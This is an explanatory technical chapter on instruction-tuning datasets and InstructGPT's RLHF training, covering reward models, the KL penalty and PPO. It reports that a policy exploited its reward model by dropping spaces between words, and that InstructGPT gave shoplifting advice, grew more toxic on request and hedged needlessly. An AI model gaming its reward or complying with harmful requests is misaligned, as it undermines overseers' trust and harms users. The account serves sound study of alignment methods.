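FLAN's instructions were typically a single sentence. Five months earlier, *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) had used much more detailed ones. Researchers often build datasets by paying crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online, to write or label the items. Mishra and colleagues asked the creators of nine datasets for the instructions they had given these workers. They split the instructions into single steps, producing 61 tasks, and organized each task's instructions under headings such as a definition, things to avoid, and good and bad examples. They named the collection Natural Instructions.

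They trained BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. With full instructions, it scored 32 on a version of ROUGE, which measures word overlap, compared with 13 for the same model trained and tested without instructions. Extra training tasks helped only the model that had instructions. Models trained separately on each test task averaged 66, so instructions were still a poor replacement for training data from the task itself.

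Mishra and colleagues also stress that BART beat GPT-3, a model more than a thousand times larger, which scored 24. This result depends on the prompt including examples of wrong answers, which greatly lowered GPT-3's score. Without those examples, GPT-3 scored 44 and BART scored 35.

T0 was trained on prompts that worded the same task in many different ways. Webson and colleagues invited the research community to write prompts and encouraged contributors to be creative, and 36 people from 24 institutions took part. In one prompt, the user is an administrator of the question site Quora who wants to know whether two posts are the same question and can be merged. The collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and T0 used part of it. The team held out four types of task from the training of a single 11-billion-parameter model, whereas FLAN had needed a new model for each held-out cluster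 of tasks. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

Training T0 on an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between wordings on 7. This conflicts with FLAN's result on templates. Webson and colleagues suspect that their prompts differed more from one another than FLAN's did, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Wording also had a large effect on GPT-3 without instruction tuning. Of the ten phrasings of RTE they tried, one scored 59% and the other nine did roughly as well as guessing.

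Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, increased the number of tasks. With 88 contributors they assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. The average definition runs to 57 words, compared with 8 in FLAN, and most tasks also come with examples. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, on 757 of these tasks and tested it on 119 others in English:

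| Model | Score (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer from an example in the prompt | 28.5 |
| T5, the base model of T0 and Tk-Instruct | 30.2 |
| T0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

The most informative result is that T0 barely improved on its base model here, although it had outperformed GPT-3 on its own tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the style of the instructions, which differed greatly from T0's training prompts. A separate experiment supports their explanation. A model trained only on definitions scored 45.0 when tested with definitions but 36.4 when tested with two examples and no definition. A model trained on two examples scored 49.3 with examples and 22.4 with a definition alone. Models trained on both could handle either. The ability to follow instructions therefore depended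 partly on whether their format was familiar, and Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT is partly due to its training in the format of the test.

The same study varied the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task separately. Each doubling of the number of tasks improved performance on new tasks by about the same amount, but using more than 64 examples per task brought no further improvement. A smaller T5 trained on all 757 tasks even did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128.

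### 1,836 tasks and worked reasoning

In October 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google combined most of this material in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis by an overlapping team, describes the data as the original FLAN datasets, the T0 prompts and Super-NaturalInstructions, with additional sets for dialogue, programming and reasoning. Chung and colleagues used the resulting 1,836 tasks to train Flan-T5, a family of models that Google released publicly, and Flan-PaLM, which it did not. Flan-PaLM was based on PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters.

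| Collection | Date | Size | Instructions | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | April 2021 | 61 tasks | Crowdworker guidelines with examples | 140 million |
| FLAN | September 2021 | 62 datasets | Ten short templates per dataset | 137 billion |
| T0 | October 2021 | 62 datasets | Varied prompts from volunteers | 11 billion |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | April 2022 | 1,616 tasks | Long definitions with examples | 13 billion |
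| Flan 2022 | October 2022 | 1,836 tasks | Prompts with and without examples, some with reasoning | 540 billion |

The sizes are not strictly comparable, since each group defined a task differently.

The reasoning data taught chain of thought, in which the target contains the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. For an arithmetic word problem, the model learns to write out the calculation before the result. There were few of these datasets compared with the rest, but they improved more than reasoning scores. When Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 without them, it scored 24.6 instead of 34.1 on reasoning tests with examples in the prompt, and 46.9 instead of 52.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

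Two simpler additions mattered at least as much for MMLU. One was to turn tasks around, as FLAN had done occasionally, so that the model also learned to write a question for a given answer. Without this, the MMLU score dropped to 41.2. The other was to mix prompts that contained examples with prompts that did not. Training a small model on this mixture improved its performance on both kinds of prompt. Including examples in as little as 5% of the prompts could noticeably improve performance on prompts without them.

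Longpre and colleagues also compared the collections by training the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each. Without examples in the prompt, the MMLU scores were 35.6 for Super-NaturalInstructions, 41.4 for the original FLAN data, 46.1 for the T0 prompts and 50.3 for the combined collection. This is better evidence than any comparison between finished models, because the base model is the same throughout. It also shows that having more tasks is not enough, since Super-NaturalInstructions has by far the most tasks of the three older collections and scored lowest. The model trained on the combined collection slightly outscored OPT-IML-Max, a 175-billion-parameter model from another project with a largely overlapping set of tasks, although the two also differ in pretraining and design.

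### Does instruction tuning need a large model?

Later results cast doubt on FLAN's finding that instruction tuning harms models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Webson and colleagues found gains on held-out tasks with a 3-billion-parameter version of T0. Longpre and colleagues trained five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,836 tasks, and for every size but the smallest, MMLU scores kept rising up to the full 1,836. They suggest that even the second smallest model may not have run out of capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that about 40 tasks use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model.

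However, all of these models come from the T5 family, which differs from FLAN in more than size. The main difference is that T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole input at once and in both directions, as well as a decoder, which then writes the output. FLAN and GPT-3 have only a decoder, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it (Amatriain, Sankar and colleagues, 2024, *Transformer models*). T5 was first trained to fill in missing pieces of text, which Webson and colleagues consider much better preparation than FLAN's. They also suggest that their more varied prompts may explain the conflicting results. Comparing T0 with FLAN cannot show which of these differences mattered.

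A small decoder can also learn from instruction tuning, as T5 did. In an exercise by Lambert, the reader fine-tunes OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter decoder, on about 10,000 human-written examples. The model initially rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. This shows that a model far below 8 billion parameters has enough capacity to learn to respond to a request. It doesn't show that the model improved on unfamiliar benchmark tasks, which is what FLAN's experiment tested.

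The later results overturn FLAN's finding that instruction tuning hurts small models, at least as a general rule, along with its explanation about capacity. The measurement may well be right for LaMDA-PT with about 40 training tasks and short templates. Larger models still did better in all of these studies.

### Tasks that researchers could score

Researchers had built most of these datasets to measure progress, which required answers that a program could check. They therefore favoured questions with one right answer, labels from a short list, and text that could be compared with a reference. Mishra and colleagues tested models only on tasks that could be scored automatically with reasonable reliability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs in their dataset are mostly short, and that a model can score well on tasks such as grammar correction by copying the input unchanged. FLAN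 could take in only 1,024 tokens, too few for most of the summarization datasets, so its developers did not test it on summarization.

People ask language models for other things, such as a plan, a letter or an explanation for a particular reader, and these requests have many good answers. A model could also score well on benchmarks and still fail at simple requests in odd ways. FLAN could not return the second word of a sentence, and when told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish.

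The training still carried over to open-ended requests to some extent. According to Longpre and colleagues, Chung and colleagues found that people preferred the responses of instruction-tuned models on such tasks, even though the training used no human feedback. Longpre and colleagues considered it an open question how far this could go without paying people to write or judge responses. Projects such as Self-Instruct, released in December 2022, were already using models to write the instructions. Lambert now advises developers to choose training prompts that resemble the ones the model will receive in use. OpenAI had taken that approach with InstructGPT, and its labelers clearly preferred the result to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 data.

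## How InstructGPT was trained, 2022

OpenAI wanted to train GPT-3 on its customers' actual requests, but customers seldom wrote plain requests. They used GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets outside programs send text to a model, and sent it documents to finish, such as a numbered list of baby names that stopped after the second name. Customers would have written instructions for a model that accepted them, but nobody had built one yet. Ouyang and colleagues therefore started by asking their labelers to write prompts.

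### Prompts from labelers, then from customers

For some prompts, the labelers made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For others, they wrote an instruction with worked examples, such as a request to judge the mood of a tweet followed by several tweets and their labels. They also wrote prompts for uses that people had described when applying for API access. To keep those applications private, a separate labeler first reduced them to vague descriptions.

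OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to these prompts and gave customers a test version in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for using OpenAI's models directly. This gave them a reason to write instructions, which the team collected. Each time customers switched to one of these models, they saw an alert that OpenAI might train on their prompts. The team collected no data from customers' finished products, where informed consent was harder to get.

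The team dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 from each customer, and removed personal information from the training set. It also put all of a customer's prompts in the same set, whether training, validation or test. A customer may send the same template many times with different text filled in, so a random split could have put near copies of training prompts in the test set.

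Labelers classified 46% of the customers' prompts as requests for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were open questions, and 11% were requests for ideas. Classification tasks, which were common in the public datasets, made up less than 4%. About 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

Training had three steps, each with its own set of prompts:

| Step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
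|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| 2. Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI trained policies of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in this way.

### Step 1: imitating demonstrations

The first step was instruction tuning on answers written by labelers instead of answers from public datasets. The 12,725 demonstrations cover fewer than 12,725 different instructions, because some instructions came with several worked examples. If a labeler wrote an instruction with six examples, the team could make six training items from it, each using one example as the question and putting the other five in the prompt. This probably explains why labeler-written prompts were long, with a median of 324 tokens, and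 their answers short, with a median of 18.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, which usually means that a model is memorizing its training data and that training should stop. They continued because further passes improved both the labelers' ratings and the reward model's scores.

The loss depends on the labeler's exact words, so a model that would write an equally good answer in different words still gets a high loss. The team therefore chose its final supervised models by reward model score, which predicted labelers' preferences better than the loss did. The reward model comes from step 2, so the steps overlapped in practice.

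The team used these 16-pass models mainly as a baseline for judging InstructGPT. For reinforcement learning, it trained separate starting models with only two passes over the demonstrations and 10% pretraining text mixed in. It also tried other settings, which made little difference to the final policies.

### Step 2: a reward model from rankings

Labelers saw between four and nine responses to each prompt. They rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. Then they ranked all the responses, with ties for those of similar quality. For this training data, they prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness.

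A ranking of $K$ responses gives one comparison for each of its $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of four gives 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. To collect those 36 one pair at a time, the team would have had to show labelers 72 responses instead of nine. The 33,207 training rankings therefore contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the team dropped.

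However, comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model could meet the same response in eight separate updates, and it overfitted within a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one item in a training batch. The loss for that item is the average of the usual pairwise loss, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeler ranked higher and $y_l$ the one ranked lower:

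$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Each response now affects only one update per pass. The reward model also processes each response only once and reuses its score in all eight pairs, which saves a lot of computing. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt equal weight. Otherwise, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

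The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. A larger reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable. This made it less suitable as the starting point for the value function, another network needed in step 3. Using 175 billion parameters for both the reward model and the value function would also have made step 3 require far more compute. In early experiments, policies trained against the 6-billion-parameter reward model were as strong as those trained against a larger one. The team used the same reward model for all three policy sizes, which made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

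The team started this reward model from a GPT-3 model it had already fine-tuned on public question-answering and inference datasets. This choice was "mostly for historical reasons", and starting from plain GPT-3 worked about as well. Since the pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, the team added a constant to the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

The scores were useful but far from perfect. In a test of several reward models, each predicted the choices of the labelers whose rankings it was trained on about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two labelers agreed. Most of the ranked responses came from supervised models, so the reward model had less training data on the kind of responses it would score in step 3. OpenAI could repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting new rankings from the latest policy each time, and some of its comparisons did come from policies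 trained with reinforcement learning.

### Step 3: the reward and its penalty

The last step needs no new labels. The program picks one of the 31,144 prompts, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because a response has no effect on the next prompt, just as one pull of the lever has no effect on the next. Lambert contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an action changes the situation the agent faces next. The agent there also usually starts with no skills, while this policy can already write. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, so each prompt came up about eight times.

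The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, contains more than the score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first average is over customer prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ generated by the policy $\pi_\phi$, which has weights $\phi$. The second is over passages $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data.

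The score from the reward model is $r(x,y)$. The part after the minus sign is the KL penalty, which compares the policy with $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, a frozen copy of the model it started as. If both are equally likely to write $y$, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so there is no penalty. If training has made $y$ more likely, the logarithm is positive and reduces the reward. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty, and OpenAI set it to 0.02. The final term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so it is higher when the policy still predicts ordinary text well. Its weight, $\gamma$, was 27.8.

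An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty changes the outcome. Suppose the policy writes two responses to the same prompt, each 100 tokens long. Response A scores 2.0 and has a log ratio of 6, so the policy is about 400 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. That is an average increase of about 6% per token. Response B scores 2.3 and has a log ratio of 30, so the policy is about ten trillion times as likely to write it, an average increase of about 35% per token.

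$$\text{A: } 2.0 - 0.02 \times 6 = 1.88 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 2.3 - 0.02 \times 30 = 1.70$$

B has the higher score but A has the higher net reward, so training favours A.

If a policy wrote only the best 1 in 400 of the starting model's responses, each of those responses would have a log ratio of about 6. A policy can reach that level by selecting among responses the starting model would write anyway. A log ratio of 30 would correspond to the best one in ten trillion, a response the starting model would practically never write.

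The result depends on the price:

| $\beta$ | Net reward of A | Net reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 2 | −10.00 | −57.70 |

With no penalty, B wins because its score is higher. At a $\beta$ of 2, the penalty outweighs the scores so heavily that the policy can hardly change. Ouyang and colleagues tested different values of $\beta$. Labelers gave poor ratings to policies trained with a $\beta$ of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

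The charge also grows as the policy shifts towards a response, which gives the process a natural stopping point. If A nets more than B, the policy gains by making A more likely, but this raises A's log ratio and lowers its net reward. Leaving the pretraining term aside, the best possible policy is the one at which every response to a prompt nets the same amount. Lambert derives the formula for it:

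$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the ideal policy's probability for each response is proportional to the starting model's probability times a factor that grows with the score. In the example, B scores 0.3 points more than A, so its log ratio should be 0.3 / 0.02 = 15 higher. It is actually 24 higher, so the policy has gone too far towards B. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.

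### What the penalty guards against

A policy trained to score highly can drift towards unusual responses that the reward model overrates. The penalty discourages this drift. It is called a KL penalty because the log ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The penalty is small when the policy stops giving certain kinds of answer. If it drops half of what the starting model would write, each remaining response becomes twice as likely, and the penalty is only 0.014. The penalty is much larger when the policy writes text that was extremely unlikely under the starting model. It therefore discourages strange text but does little to preserve variety.

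The KL penalty can still fail to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes two runs with a one-billion-parameter summarizing model in which the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. With that project's $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. The reward model's scores had risen by more than that, so the total reward still increased. But the policy had started to leave out the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". OpenAI's GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred these summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

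According to Lambert, most RLHF systems in 2026 still use a KL penalty of this kind, but many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers have turned it off.

### How PPO changes the policy

PPO is the algorithm that adjusts the weights to increase this reward. Like earlier methods, it makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than expected, and less likely if they led to a worse one. At each token, the basic update is

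$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\; A_t$$

where $a_t$ is the token that the policy chose and $s_t$ is the text before it. The first factor is the change in the weights that makes this token more likely. The second, $A_t$, is called the advantage. Supervised fine-tuning does much the same with an advantage of 1 for every token of a demonstration. In PPO the tokens come from the policy itself, and the advantage can be negative.

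The expected reward comes from the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come at each position in a response. Suppose it estimates 1.5 for some prompt. A response with a net reward of 1.88 exceeds the estimate by 0.38, so its tokens become more likely, while one with a net reward of 1.20 falls short by 0.30, so its tokens become less likely. Without this comparison, the update would encourage both responses, because both rewards are positive. The actual calculation is more detailed than this example, because the estimate changes from token to token. The program also subtracts the KL penalty at each token, but adds the reward model's score only at the end.

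Generating responses is slow, so it helps to make several updates from each batch. But after the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the advantages become less and less accurate as a guide. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the OpenAI paper that introduced PPO, warn that repeated updates of the basic kind often lead to "destructively large policy updates". PPO keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved since the batch was written:

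$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

It then maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. InstructGPT used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, raising its probability to 12% would increase the PPO objective, but raising it further on the same batch would not.

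The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Smaller value | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Makes the token more likely |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Makes the token less likely |

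In the first row, a good token has become less likely. Clipping alone would fix the value at 0.8, and a fixed value has zero gradient, so the token would not affect the update. The minimum is the unclipped 0.7, which still varies with the token's probability, so PPO can correct the mistake. A token stops affecting the update only when its probability has already moved far enough in the right direction.

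Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is the result of a random policy and 1 is the best result for the task. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the average was 0.82. Without clipping it was −0.39, mostly because one simulated robot ended up much worse than random. The best version that replaced clipping with a KL penalty on each update scored 0.74. These were very small networks learning to move, so the results are weak evidence about how well clipping works for text, but OpenAI had already used PPO for its summarization models.

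Clipping limits how much the model changes within one batch, and the limit resets with the next. A token that became 1.2 times as likely in each of ten batches would end up 6.2 times as likely, and InstructGPT's training had about 500 batches of 512 episodes. The KL penalty compares the model with the same frozen model throughout training, so it grows with the total change. InstructGPT's updates were already fairly cautious, because the team split each batch into eight parts and used each part once, while the *N+* project went through every batch four times.

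### Adding pretraining text

The first policies that OpenAI trained with PPO did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax. They worried that a large loss would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models, and they reduced it with the last term of the objective. For every episode of reinforcement learning, they also took eight random examples from GPT-3's pretraining data, computed the ordinary pretraining update, multiplied it by $\gamma$, and added it to the PPO update. They named the resulting models PPO-ptx and released results for them under the name InstructGPT.

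On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the largest GPT-3 model scored 69.8 with examples in the prompt. The PPO model scored 52.0 and the PPO-ptx model 69.9. On DROP, which requires some arithmetic with facts from a passage, GPT-3 scored 35.3, PPO 27.8 and PPO-ptx 33.3, so mixing in pretraining data recovered most of the loss.

A stronger KL penalty, which also keeps the policy close to an earlier model, did not fully restore performance on the two benchmarks, and it sharply reduced the reward. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using GPT-3 itself as the reference and raising $\beta$ as far as 2, a hundred times its normal value. A likely reason is that the penalty is computed only on responses to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those responses and still lose abilities that the prompts rarely require, while random pretraining text covers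 a much wider range.

The weight $\gamma$ and the amount of pretraining text were compromises. On the smallest model, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more reversed the losses, but higher values reduced the reward. With four pretraining examples per episode instead of eight, the policy often got worse at predicting ordinary text as training went on. In early tests, labelers gave better ratings with 32 examples, but training took several times as long, and even the chosen ratio of eight doubled the training time. Longer training undid some of the benefit. When the team doubled the number of episodes for the smallest model, its benchmark scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

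### How much computing it took

OpenAI measured the computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ calculations per second for a whole day.

| Training run, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO with pretraining updates | 60 | 1.6% |

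Reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning. The policy had to generate every response one token at a time, and training on pretraining text added further updates. Training also required running four networks: the policy, its frozen starting copy, the reward model and the value function. For the largest InstructGPT model, these had 362 billion parameters in total. The total would have been 700 billion if the reward model and value function had been as large as the policy.

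The figures for fine-tuning and PPO each cover a single run. They leave out the reward model, the labelers' pay, and the many trial runs the team used to choose its settings. Ouyang and colleagues say that even with experiments included, the total was a fraction of what was spent on GPT-3.

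## What InstructGPT changed, and whose intentions it followed

OpenAI tested InstructGPT mainly by asking labelers which responses they preferred. The test set had about 3,200 prompts, all from customers whose prompts the team had kept out of training. Labelers compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, a convenient baseline because it performed near the middle of the range.

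When labeling the training data, the labelers had put helpfulness first, but for these tests Ouyang and colleagues told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more on most tasks. Labelers could still favour a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine, law or loans. In borderline cases, they had to choose the response they would rather get from a customer assistant. If this change affected the results, it probably put InstructGPT at a disadvantage, because its reward model had been trained on the old priorities.

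### What each step added

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompts began with a prefix that had won a contest among OpenAI researchers.

The test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because customers had written them for early versions of InstructGPT. The team therefore repeated the comparison with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results hardly changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

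Labelers liked the outputs of GPT-3 alone least. Adding the prefix helped, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations helped more, and reinforcement learning from comparisons brought a further improvement. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the supervised baseline's 73% of the time. Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to their preferences.

These percentages show the order of the models better than the distances between them. For example, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN data beat the baseline 30% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, InstructGPT should then beat the FLAN version 87% of the time, but it won only 78%, so a single scale of quality does not fit all three results.

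TruthfulQA gives a clearer view of what demonstrations and comparisons each contributed. It has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true but not as informative. These are the automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
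| Supervised fine-tuning | 52% | 27% |
| PPO | 76% | 75% |
| PPO with pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 71% | 69% |

The supervised model gave many more true answers than GPT-3, but almost all of the increase came from answers with no useful information. Only the models trained on comparisons gave many more answers that were both true and informative. Another language model judged these answers, though, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the gains from PPO. They describe the improvement measured by human judges as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 at the same size.

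### Why the public datasets fell short

To compare InstructGPT with the instruction tuning of 2021, the team fine-tuned one copy of the largest GPT-3 on about 900,000 examples from the FLAN data and another on about as many from the T0 data. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prefix, and worse than the supervised baseline, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 examples. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the FLAN version's reward model score levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

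The main reason seems to be that customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57% of their prompts. The classification and question answering common in public datasets made up about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that public datasets contain too little variety.

This comparison favored InstructGPT, which had trained on prompts from the same source as the test. The result therefore supports training on the requests a model will receive, but it doesn't show that InstructGPT was better at the tasks in FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues expected the most broadly capable model to train on both kinds of data.

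### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Labelers also marked specific faults in each response. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at attempting the right task and at obeying explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. Violent content and most other serious faults were too rare in responses to customers' prompts to compare the models usefully.

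To measure toxicity, the team gave the models 5,000 sentence openings from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts, chosen to range from innocuous to very toxic. An automatic tool then scored the continuations from 0 to 1. The average depended on the instruction that came before the sentence:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
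| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the instruction called for respect, and human raters found the same. When the instruction called for offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic. This gap was wider at 6 billion parameters, where InstructGPT scored 0.512 and GPT-3 scored 0.261. Both differences are what one would expect from a model that had become better at following instructions, good or bad.

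InstructGPT showed no improvement in bias over GPT-3. The team measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as a mechanic who is "he" in one and "she" in the other. A model scores 1 bit of entropy if it gives both sentences equal probability, and 0 if it gives all the probability to one. On a set of 1,508 pairs called CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 scored 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413. When instructed to be respectful, GPT-3 scored 0.362 and InstructGPT 0.243, which for a single pair would mean probabilities of about 96% and 4%.

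This is a crude measure, because a model that always preferred the sentence against the stereotype would also get a low score. There is still no settled way to measure bias, even with newer tests. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and examined five in depth. Of those five, the one that looked least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

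### Socks, pumpkins and shoplifting

InstructGPT often accepted false premises. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain leave its altered state. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to reject them. Under the instructions for the final tests, however, a response to a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail should correct the premise rather than call the matter unclear.

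InstructGPT also hedged when a plain answer would do. Asked about a cannonball hitting a pumpkin, GPT-3 had answered that pumpkins are magnets. InstructGPT's answer avoided that error, but it opened with a caveat that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed the factors involved, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The likely cause is that the labelers were told to reward humility about uncertain matters. If they ranked cautious answers higher, the reward model would have learned to score caution highly even where it was unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this but did not test it.

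OpenAI's researchers thought that perhaps InstructGPT's most serious failure was that it usually did what the user asked, even when this could cause harm. When asked about stealing from a grocery store, GPT-3 listed similar questions, while InstructGPT gave practical advice. OpenAI had deliberately left refusals for later work, because whether a response is harmful depends on how it is used, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

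Some of the new behaviour carried over to requests that were rare in training. InstructGPT could answer questions about code, and it wrote a story in French about a time-travelling frog, which GPT-3 had failed to do. But the evidence is a handful of selected prompts. When the team asked for the same story in Swedish, the model wrote it mostly in English.

### The alignment tax

Training on pretraining text restored most of what PPO had cost on SQuAD and DROP when the prompt contained examples. Without examples, the recovery was less complete. These are the scores at 175 billion parameters:

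| Test, no examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (inference) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

InstructGPT scored almost 50% lower than GPT-3 on DROP. The supervised model, trained without reinforcement learning, declined nearly as much, so RLHF cannot be the only cause. But InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and RTE.

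Part of the alignment tax may reflect style more than ability. SQuAD and DROP score answers by word overlap with a short reference, so a model loses points for answering correctly in a full sentence. HellaSwag and RTE only require a choice between options, and InstructGPT did well on both. But style can't explain all of it, since translation scores also fell, and a translation has to be a full sentence anyway.

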